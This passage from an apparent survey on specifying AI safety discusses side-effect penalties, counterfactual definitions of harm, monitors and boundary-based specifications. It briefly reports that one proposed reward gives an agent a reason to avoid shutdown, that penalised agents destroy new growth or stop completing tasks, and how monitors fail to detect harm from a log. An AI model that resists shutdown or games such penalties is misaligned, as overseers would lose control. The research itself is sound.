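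The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. An agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt is then penalized only once, and breaking the vase afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. But delayed damage can go unpenalized. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing in the latest step. Both research groups deal with this by simulating what happens if the agent takes the action and then stays inactive, and comparing that with what happens if it stays inactive throughout.

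*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a case in which this correction backfires. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, closing the door would add a second penalty, since that changes the future again.

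People want the agent to close the door again but not to undo the rescue, because opening the door was only a means to the rescue. None of the three baselines contains that information. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent's side effects are measured against doing nothing, it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better baseline, but somebody would have to define an equivalent for every task.

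### Experiments in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, simple games on a board of squares. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 20 times. A hidden score, which the agent never received, recorded whether it had done the task without damage, with 1 for ideal behaviour and 0 for the unwanted kind. In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. The results for discounted relative reachability were:

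| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the sushi and vase worlds, the agent did fairly well with no penalty, so a badly chosen baseline created a new problem.

These tests also somewhat favored the penalties, because for each world the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. This is a fair way to find out whether any value works, but a designer who had such a score could have included it in the reward.

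Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, giving 1 point for completing the task and deducting 2, hidden from the agent, for causing the side effect. An ordinary agent pushed a box into a corner and bumped into a person. The full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five tests. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two, including the one with a vase on a conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the baseline and to counting only losses, and expect that the method would pass all five tests if it used their choices for both.

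The penalty weight λ had a sharp upper limit. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could earn no further reward on any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty was then exactly 1, which made the reward for finishing 1 − λ, and the agent never finished if λ was above 1.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns and for reaching an exit. Fragile green patterns lie in between and carry no points. To measure side effects, the researchers compared where the green cells ended up with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. There were 100 test levels of each type, and each agent played every level ten times.

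"SafeLife 1.0" tested a simple penalty of λ for each cell that differed from the starting state. On static boards where the agent had to remove patterns, raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced the side-effect score from 0.27 to 0.10, but the share of the task the agent completed fell from 76 to 53 percent. On boards with randomly growing yellow patterns, a penalty of only 0.5 raised the disturbance to those patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the board in its starting state. When the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 to 6.7 percent without protecting the green cells.

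Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then brought attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images of random play. The table compares their agent with one trained in the same way without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
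|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy board | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% |

On the last task, the agent with the simple penalty for changed cells usually earned no reward. On two of the three static boards, this penalty protected green cells better than attainable utility preservation did, but it reduced reward more.

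These results were good for a method that used no information about green cells, but they were much less clean than in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same boards used for training. In an additional experiment, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers. They warn developers not to rely blindly on "even a well-tested side effect penalty".

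### From penalties to language-model agents

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines side effects by the tasks an agent might have to do later. The agent gets an extra reward for remaining able to do them. This makes the measure's purpose clearer but leaves open which future tasks to include. The paper suggests learning that from human feedback. According to Lindner and colleagues, the proposal also discourages offsetting, because the agent continues to receive rewards after it has finished. They object that this gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

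*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when testing the agents, rather than when training them. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, gives an agent a task that doesn't mention possible harm to animals, and measures whether the agent uses extra fuel to avoid that harm.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested an explicit penalty with agents that do each other favours, including "trap" favours that can harm a team that isn't present. The penalty cut the rate of harm among these favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, while the share of favours that the agents granted fell only from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. This is a useful improvement, but the penalty applies to one harm that the researchers had named in advance, so it is closer to Weld and Etzioni's list than to a general measure of change.

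### Turning a penalty into a limit

As with the tea robot's penalty for scalds, a large enough reward can outweigh any of these penalties. A verifier needs a limit instead:

`G (d ≤ θ)`

The deviation d must never exceed a threshold θ. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty partly because strict constraints are inflexible. An agent that must never make the starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, even if someone wants one, because it can't restore the broken eggs. A suitable θ would allow small irreversible changes like this.

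But the value of d depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose a kitchen has twelve eggs and the agent breaks three. If the description records only how many eggs are whole, there are 13 possible states, and the agent can no longer reach 3 of them:

d = 3/13 ≈ 0.23

If it records each egg separately, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the agent can reach only 512 of them afterwards:

d = 1 − 512/4,096 = 0.875

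With θ = 0.5, the same omelette is acceptable under one description and forbidden under the other, so a regulator couldn't set the threshold without also approving the description.

The description also has to include what people care about. If it leaves out the vase, the measure won't count breaking it. But the description shouldn't include everything. Lindner and colleagues note that many real environments are chaotic, so even ordinary movements can eventually change the weather. If the measure counts every such difference, the agent either stops acting or needs a limit so loose that it allows real damage. The description should therefore include vases and hurricanes but leave out small differences in clouds.

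Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. That would probably help, but the weights would then contain much of the information in the list of unwanted side effects that the general measure was supposed to replace.

Limits on side effects are hard to set when small effects add up. Under the simpler description of the eggs, with a stepwise baseline, each broken egg counts as 1/13, or about 0.08. A limit of 0.1 per step would let the agent break all twelve, one at a time. A limit on the total would prevent this, but opening a door would use up part of the agent's allowance even if the agent closed it again. A limit for each agent also doesn't limit the combined effect of many agents. If a thousand delivery robots each leave the one small scratch they are allowed on a lift door, they will ruin the door without any of them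 breaking the rule.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise the weight λ after bad outcomes and lower it after safe ones, instead of choosing a fixed value. This provably keeps the long-run average of bad outcomes near a chosen target. Somebody still has to define a bad outcome, and a single disaster can still happen even if the average stays near the target.

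The verifier would also have to calculate d. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a room with 40 objects that can each be intact or broken has about a trillion states. Attainable utility preservation needs far less computation, but in practice it relies on learned estimates of what the agent could achieve, and those estimates would become part of the trust base.

One general limit does have a proof behind it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli show that if an agent can certainly get from one state to another within k steps, and back again within k steps, then for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the values of the two states differ by at most:

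(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With γ = 0.97 and k = 5, the bound is about 4.7, while the largest possible value is about 33. The result covers every such goal, including any the designer never wrote down, so a rule like "never do anything you can't undo within five steps" would provide some guarantee without requiring the designer to list the goals.

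That rule would forbid making an omelette. It also limits only what the agent loses, so a care robot could lock a resident in the bathroom and unlock the door five steps later without violating the rule.

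## Harm to people

A definition counts locking a resident in the bathroom as harm only if it refers to how well off the resident is. Philosophers have argued over such definitions for decades, and since 2022 some definitions have been precise enough for a computer to evaluate.

### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Amputating a gangrenous leg leaves a patient badly off, but if she would otherwise have died, the surgeon hasn't harmed her overall.

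Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. It has two treatments:

- The gentle treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway.
- The risky treatment cures 80 percent of patients and kills 20 percent.

With either treatment, 80 percent of patients recover. According to Richens and his co-authors, doctors still prefer the gentle treatment because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. A limit on the death rate can't express that preference, because both treatments satisfy the same limit, written `P<=0.2 [ F dead ]` in the notation used for the tea robot.

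Telling them apart takes a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each outcome from its causes, including background factors that nobody controls. This one has three independent factors:

- *r*: the patient would recover without treatment (probability 0.5).
- *s*: the patient is resistant to the gentle treatment (0.4).
- *g*: the patient is allergic to the risky treatment (0.2).

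The equations are:

untreated: recovers if r
gentle: recovers if r ∨ ¬s
risky: recovers if ¬g

Evaluating the equations again with a different treatment but the same background factors shows what would have happened to a patient. A patient who dies under the gentle treatment must be resistant to it and unable to recover on her own, so she would have died untreated too. Under the risky treatment, 10% of patients (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1) die of the allergy but would have recovered untreated.

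In general, the expected harm of an action *a* is:

harm(a) = Σ P(y, y\*) · max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here *y* is the outcome of the action, *y\** is the outcome that the same person would have had under a default action, and the utility *U* measures how good an outcome is for that person. The sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. The maximum counts only cases in which the person ends up worse off, so a benefit to one patient can't cancel a harm to another. If recovery is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the gentle treatment has a harm of 0 and the risky one has a harm of 0.1.

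The benefits, defined in the same way, are 0.3 and 0.4, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments.

### Putting a price on harm

Richens and colleagues make an agent's choices depend on the difference by subtracting λ times the harm from its utility. They used this method to choose a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. Without a penalty, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 it fell to 17.3 mg. Near the optimum, harm rises steeply with the dose while the effect hardly changes, so a somewhat lower dose reduces the expected harm by 90 percent and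 the expected improvement by only 2 percent.

That is a good trade, but the amounts are small. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. The result also depends on the model's assumption about how the same patient would have done on a dose of zero, which the trials did not observe.

Another of their examples shows how penalising harm differs from penalising variance. Alice has made an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade. It either multiplies the investment or cancels it, depending on the size of the penalty, because it treats market fluctuations as effects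 of its own actions. An agent that penalises harm makes the trade if λ is above about 12.

If λ is lower, the agent multiplies the investment by 20. The expected gain is $1,900 and the expected harm is about $158, so a modest penalty for harm isn't enough to prevent this, as with scalds.

Richens and colleagues also prove a result about "factual" objectives, which depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Human ratings of what an AI did are one example. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, the environment can change so that an agent maximising the objective may choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. In outline, the proof constructs two environments that produce identical data but different amounts of harm. The objective ranks actions the same way in both, so it must be wrong in one.

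The same construction limits their own proposal. An agent that penalises harm avoids the problem only if it has the right causal model, and an agent that learns from data alone can't tell the two environments apart either.

### When the damage would have happened anyway

In the same year, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, published a rival definition. One of them had heard Richens give a talk on the subject. They define an action as harming a person if two conditions hold:

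1. The outcome is worse for her than a default utility, the level of well-being that she could reasonably expect.
2. The action, rather than some available alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here means actual causation, which Halpern defined in earlier work. To test whether an action caused an outcome, one imagines a different action and may hold other facts fixed as they actually were.

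This matters in cases of preemption, where one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. One nearby camp holds refugees, and another holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake.

If the default is not to bomb, the basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero, since the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody, which is true only because the drone killed the refugees first. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have survived without the bomb, so the drone harmed them. Most people would agree that it did. A safety specification that permits killing anyone already in mortal danger has a serious loophole.

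Richens and colleagues address this problem with a more general formula that counts harm only along chosen causal paths. In their version of the problem, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. They ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, so the direct harm is the full value of the clubs. The same method works for the drone. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has explained how to choose the paths, which lets a modeller adjust the result.

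The reply is that some such choice is unavoidable. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. Or suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Richens and colleagues show that both stories have the same equations and the same ranking of outcomes. But many people think Alice harmed Bob in the first story and not in the second. A formula that uses only the equations and the ranking can't produce both judgments.

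### When somebody fails to help

The two definitions also have to distinguish harming someone from failing to help them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides against it, both groups can say he did no harm. Richens and colleagues do this by making "no gift" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues by setting the default utility to Robin's utility without the clubs.

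Suppose Alice could give Bob one of her golf clubs but doesn't, and has no duty to. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. If the default action is not giving the club, Alice did no harm. If harm is measured against a default utility instead, that default must be higher than the utility of being robbed for Eve's robbery to count as harm. Alice's decision then counts as harm too, because Bob ends up below the default and would have been better off with the club. One could give Alice and Eve separate defaults, but Beckers and his co-authors attach the default to the situation.

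Holding facts fixed can also lead to counting too much as harm. In another counterexample from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning within range of two snipers. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though he couldn't have saved him.

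Beckers and colleagues also argue that the formula of Richens and colleagues can miss harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a rare, unknown allergy. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the formula gives zero harm however ill the patient becomes. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and needn't be the morally right action. Someone who wants to know whether the medicine harmed the patient should compare giving it with giving no medicine.

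They add that the gentle treatment is harmful under Beckers's definition, because some of the patients it fails to save would have survived the risky one. Suppose the default utility is that of recovery, and the alternatives to each treatment are the other treatment and no treatment. Of the 20 percent of patients who die under the gentle treatment, 80 percent aren't allergic to the risky one, so the gentle treatment harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of patients. Of the 20 percent who die under the risky treatment, 80 percent would have recovered under the gentle one, so the risky treatment also harms 16 percent.

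| Case | Basic formula of Richens and colleagues | Definition of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drone bombs refugees who would have died anyway | No harm | Harm |
| Alice keeps her golf club | No harm | Harm |
| Officer stays on the bank | No harm | Harm |
| Gentle treatment | 0 | 16% of patients |
| Risky treatment | 10% of patients | 16% of patients |

Both definitions sometimes conflict with intuition. The rival definition closes the loophole for people in mortal danger, but it classifies many agents who merely didn't help as causing harm. With these alternatives, it also can't distinguish the two treatments, and it is harder to compute. Beckers and his co-authors admit that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, although they expect real cases to need only a few variables.

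### What the formula takes as given

Before a verifier can apply either definition, somebody has to supply at least the following:

- **The causal model.** It must cover what would have happened to each kind of individual, since average results aren't enough.
- **The utility function.** It must put burns, fear, boredom and lost money on one scale, and somebody has to decide whose scale to use. If a parent refuses a child ice cream, Beckers and colleagues suggest using the parent's utilities.
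- **The default.** This is an action in one definition and a level of well-being in the other.
- **The paths or the alternatives.** The path-based formula needs a list of the effects that count, and the rival definition needs a list of what else the agent could have done.

For the same patient and disease, the choice of default can determine whether withholding treatment counts as harm. For a passer-by with no medical duties, Richens and colleagues take "no treatment" as the default, so the harm is zero. For a doctor whose guidelines require the gentle treatment, that treatment is the default. It would save the patients who can't recover alone and aren't resistant, so the expected harm of withholding it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

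The default can also depend on local custom. Beckers and colleagues point out that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

A care robot's position could change in the same way. In its first week, having no robot is a reasonable default, so the robot does no harm if it fails to bring tea. A year later, the staff may have stopped bringing drinks, and a resident could become dehydrated if the robot stops. The default should probably change between those times, but no formula determines when. Baselines for side effects have a similar problem, but judgments about harm also depend on people's rights and duties.

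The list of alternatives can be just as contentious. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle ahead. It would hit the vehicle within 8 seconds, but the manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car therefore steers into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. If the car could only hit the fence or the vehicle, it harmed Bob but prevented something worse. Bob says that it could have alerted him and that he would have steered round the vehicle unhurt. If the model includes that third option, this justification no longer holds. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether to include the option, but it doesn't settle who is right.

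### Why watching one run isn't enough

A monitor is a program that watches a system as it runs and raises an alarm when the system breaks a rule. To check `G ¬scald` (scalding never happens), it needs only a log of what happened. A counterfactual definition of harm also depends on what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

Suppose a patient takes the risky treatment and dies. The treatment harmed her if she would have recovered without it, but not if she would have died anyway. Her medical record can be identical in both cases, so no program that reads only the record can tell them apart. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, harm isn't a property of runs, because the run alone doesn't determine whether the rule holds. The formula assigns this death a harm of 0.5, which is an average over patients who look the same.

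A monitor could use a causal model to estimate the harm. But two monitors with different models could give different verdicts on the same log, and nobody could tell from the log which was right.

More data doesn't fully solve this. As Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, explain, nobody can observe more than one of a person's potential outcomes, so a randomised trial only puts bounds on the share of patients whom a treatment harms. Richens and colleagues recommend using the upper bound when the causal model is unknown:

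P(would live untreated, dies treated) ≤ min(P(lives untreated), P(dies treated))

This specification is conservative because it can overestimate the harm but not underestimate it. For the risky treatment, the bound is min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2, twice the true figure. For the gentle treatment, it is also 0.2, although the true figure is zero. Without the causal model, the bound doesn't reflect the difference in harm between the two treatments that motivated the definition.

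A verifier can still check a limit on harm before deployment. It runs the world model twice with the same background factors, once with the system's action and once with the default, and compares the results. This requires a richer model than the probabilistic ones described for the tea robot, because a model that contains only the chance of each outcome is the same for both treatments, but the comparison depends on which patients die. A proof would establish that harm stays below the limit in the model, but nobody could confirm this afterwards by inspecting individual cases.

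### Newer definitions

Sawant and Stensrud would rather give up the counterfactual comparison. They describe three hypothetical options for tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
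| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics benefit at least half of the patients compared with no treatment. Weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones, but harm at least two thirds compared with no treatment. A hospital that switches whenever a new drug helps at least as many patients as it harms would adopt strong antibiotics, then weak ones, and then have a good reason to stop treating patients.

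The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Richens and colleagues' formula includes those amounts. On this scale, all three options have the same expected utility, 3.5, so an agent that also penalises harm would have no reason to switch to either antibiotic. But a specification that limits the share of people harmed, with current practice as the default, could have the same problem as the rule. Each update to an AI system might pass, even though the newest version would fail if compared directly with the original.

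Under Sawant and Stensrud's alternative definition, a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility. Trials can measure this, and it always gives a consistent ranking. By this measure, the gentle and risky treatments are equally good, so the choice between them depends on whether a death the doctor causes is worse than one the disease causes, as many doctors would say it is.

Other researchers have kept the comparison and extended it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to agents that make a series of decisions. An action harms someone if it works better than an alternative on average but gives that person a worse outcome. The "harm rate" is the share of people in the same state who are harmed this way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to a baseline decision and to the AI's own internal model of the world, so an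 outside verifier would first have to find out what that model is.

A much simpler approach is to set thresholds on outcomes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) defines unacceptable harm, in a worked safety case for a coding agent, as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. People can count these outcomes without imagining what would have happened otherwise. But the definition covers the whole lifetime of any product a company makes with the agent, so somebody still has to decide which deaths a product caused. The safety case assigns scenarios with several causes to the dominant one, but according to the paper, nobody has yet tested this rule on mixed cases.

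### Can a specification ever capture harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that all such attempts must remain incomplete. His argument uses information theory. Let *O* be the correct verdict on whether something is harmful, and let *I* be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the verdict is, in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that whenever harm is "external" to the specification:

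I(O; I) < H(O)

The specification therefore never removes all the uncertainty. In the proof sketch, *O* is external, so it contains information that isn't in *I*. If the two quantities were equal, *I* would fully determine *O*, which is a contradiction.

The first step already assumes the conclusion. Information theory by itself gives only:

I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I) ≤ H(O)

H(O | I) is the uncertainty about O that remains once the specification is known. The two sides are equal when this uncertainty is zero, which can happen even if O is external to the specification. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result in a notebook, the coin is external to the notebook, but the notebook contains the full one bit of information. Young would have to show that harm is unlike the coin, but only asserts this by calling harm "external".

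A later abstract, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), derives the strict inequality from externality and the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. This theorem too allows equality, so the strictness still comes from the premise. The earlier paper even writes the inequality with ≤ when it discusses how to test the claim.

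If two nurses disagree about whether the same event was harmful, no formula that takes only the event as input can match both judgments, just as no specification of PDF could match two programs that display the same file differently. One of Young's examples is whether chemotherapy that prolongs life but makes it miserable is harmful. Such disagreement is common, and it prevents a complete specification of everyone's idea of harm. But how far people disagree is an empirical question that a researcher would have to answer case by case.

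The theorem also doesn't affect conservative specifications, which don't need to match the correct verdict in every case. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with a lower ratio meaning a more dangerous system. Consider 1,000 equally likely actions, of which 100 are harmful, and two rules:

| Rule | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions forbidden | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
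| Precise | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Conservative | 0 | 400 | 0.23 |

The precise rule scores much better, although it allows ten harmful actions and the conservative one allows none. A rule that forbids everything scores zero. The ratio measures how well a rule separates harmful from harmless actions, not how much harm it lets through. Young remarks that the difficulty goes beyond adding safety margins to known quantities. That is fair, because someone still has to show that the forbidden set contains every harmful action. The proof doesn't show that this is impossible.

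A conservative rule is still unsafe if doing nothing causes harm, as it does for the doctor with a duty to treat.

Young's alternative is also conservative. In the later abstract, he proposes hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software does, as a circuit breaker responds only to the current. A rule such as `G (force ≤ 50 newtons)` needs no utility function or default, and a monitor can check it from a single run. It would prevent many injuries by robots, but it wouldn't stop a software agent from emailing a patient the wrong dosage, because sending an email exerts no force.

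## Boundary violations as a minimal specification

A limit on force is easy to check but prevents only a few kinds of harm, while a full definition of harm requires somebody to choose utilities and defaults. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, looked for something in between. In December 2022 he suggested that a short list of prohibitions might be enough to keep humanity alive, even if nobody can write down everything people value. He called this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means "relating to duty").

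### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis assumes that people already have a good world model. As Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes it, it then makes these claims:

- There is a set of features of possible futures that people can understand. A future here is one course of events in the model over a limited time.
- Each feature gives a future a score of zero or below.
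- If all the scores are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to avoid an existential catastrophe, such as extinction.
- Keeping the scores at zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology that known science allows.

In symbols, for features f₁ to fₙ, a future τ and a small tolerance ε:

fᵢ(τ) ≥ −ε for every i ⇒ humanity very probably survives

The specification assumes that a future with good scores will turn out fine. It is conservative because a future with bad scores might turn out fine too. People need to understand the features because somebody has to judge whether the assumption holds, and no proof can do that for them.

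Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), report an analogy of Dalrymple's. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. As a score, that could be:

f(τ) = min(0, 80 − loudest sound in decibels)

With a limit of 80 decibels, a concert at 95 decibels scores −15, while a conversation and total silence both score 0. Once the sound is below the limit, a system gains nothing by making the room quieter. If the score were simply 80 minus the loudness, silence would score best, and the system would have a reason to stop people talking.

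Researchers could find the limit for hearing by studying people who had lost their hearing, but nobody can study extinctions that way, so confidence in the third claim has to come from argument.

Dalrymple wanted a property Q of intermediate strength:

everything humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

Nobody knows how to write the left-hand side. The right-hand side is easy to write but far too weak, because a system could satisfy it by keeping one person alive in a cell. Dalrymple didn't expect Q to last. According to Kolly and Segerie, he hoped for rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. They warn that relying on such rules for decades could be risky.

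### Drawing a boundary with a Markov blanket

His candidate for Q was respect for boundaries, an idea he took from the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Each separates an inside from an outside, so most influence has to pass through the boundary. Boundaries are attractive for a specification because someone can protect a bacterium's membrane without knowing what, if anything, the bacterium wants.

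The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, which comes from statistics. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between an inside V and an outside E if:

P(V | B, E) = P(V | B)

Once you know B, learning about E tells you nothing more about V. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, adapts this to living things, which change over time. He divides the world into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", is the inside, such as a person's organs and thoughts.
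- A, the active boundary, is what the inside mainly controls, such as speech and movement.
- P, the passive boundary, is what the surroundings mainly control, such as what the person sees and hears.
- E is the rest of the world.

Garrabrant's earlier work on "Cartesian frames" also separates an agent from its environment. Critch's version adds time and splits the agent into its inside and its boundary.

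A perfect boundary would block all direct influence from E on V and A. Critch measures how far a real one falls short by its "infiltration", which at each step is:

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

This mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the surroundings helps you predict the person's next state and actions when you already know her present state, actions and perceptions. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines a boundary violation as this kind of infiltration.

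Suppose a woman is in a room that contains an odourless sleeping gas on half of all evenings, and the gas always puts her to sleep by the next step. She perceives the same things either way, so you can predict whether she will fall asleep only by knowing what is in the air, and the infiltration is 1 bit. If a friend instead tells her that it's late and she decides to go to bed, the friend affects her only through her hearing. Once you know what she heard, knowing how the friend behaved doesn't help you predict what she will do, so the infiltration is zero.

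But this result depends on what P includes. The gas passes through her lungs, so if P contains the full physical state of their lining and the time steps are short enough, P predicts what happens inside her and the infiltration is zero again. The same is true of a bullet and her skin. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries»* made the related objection that knowing an attack can only come through the expected surface doesn't help much.

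Another useful part of Critch's definition is the decision rule, which maps a living system's inner state and perceptions to its next action. The system survives only while it keeps following that rule, which a person stops doing when she dies.

Dalrymple made prediction the whole test, in a discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). For him a boundary isn't a region of space. It belongs to a simplified causal model of a person, in which the world reaches her only through ordinary channels. An action violates the boundary if it makes this model predict worse, relative to the best model with the same variables and any extra arrows across the boundary. In symbols:

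gap = error(simplified model) − error(best model)
violation(a) = gap after action a − gap without it

A bullet now counts as a boundary violation because the simplified model has no channel for bullets. But someone has to decide which channels are ordinary, and the second line needs a baseline, which raises the same difficulties as in side-effect penalties.

People also move. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports the objection that if the variables describe small regions of space and time, a fixed set of them can't follow a grasshopper that might jump left or right. Demski withdrew the general objection after others pointed out that a blanket requires only statistical independence, not a fixed set of nodes in a causal diagram. That may answer the objection, but Critch needs causal information to tell perceptions from actions, and a purely statistical blanket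 doesn't automatically provide it. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, adds that the Markov property doesn't determine a unique boundary or a stationary one. A verifier would therefore need to be told which of the possible boundaries to protect.

### Violence, pandemics and cancer

Kolly and Segerie write that under this rule, an AI system could have a duty to prevent violence and pandemics, which cross a person's boundary from outside. It would have no duty to prevent cancer, which develops inside the boundary, because prevention would mean interfering there. This is acceptable for a minimal specification, since cancer doesn't threaten to wipe out humanity.

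It can be unclear what counts as a boundary violation. A virus usually enters a cell without breaking through the membrane, because the cell takes it in. One commenter asked how this differs from taking in nutrients if the definition can't mention the cell's preferences. Cancer is also hard to classify, because some cases start with a chemical that someone else put in the water.

In the same discussion, another commenter gave Dalrymple a list of test cases. He answered each of them:

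| Action | Violation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Speech uses the ordinary senses |
| Destroying all her food sources | Almost surely not | Food needs a separate rule |
| Withholding a cure | No | Failing to help doesn't count as an effect |
| Sealing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably | The model expects her to be able to walk down the street |
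| Giving her food that she would have bought | Probably not | She can refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade that an advert has primed her to accept | No | The offer only exploits an existing habit |
| Showing her the advert | Maybe | It depends how unusual the advert is |

These answers are fairly consistent, but "probably" appears three times in seven cases, and a verifier would need a number.

A surgeon's knife crosses a boundary, the patient's skin. Under Critch's principle for such cases, a crossing isn't a violation if the organism opens its boundary by its own decision rule. His example is two single-celled organisms that each open up in this way to exchange DNA. Dalrymple agreed that a specification needs something like this, or an overzealous guardian would stop the surgeon, but in early 2024 he said he didn't yet see how to work out the mathematics.

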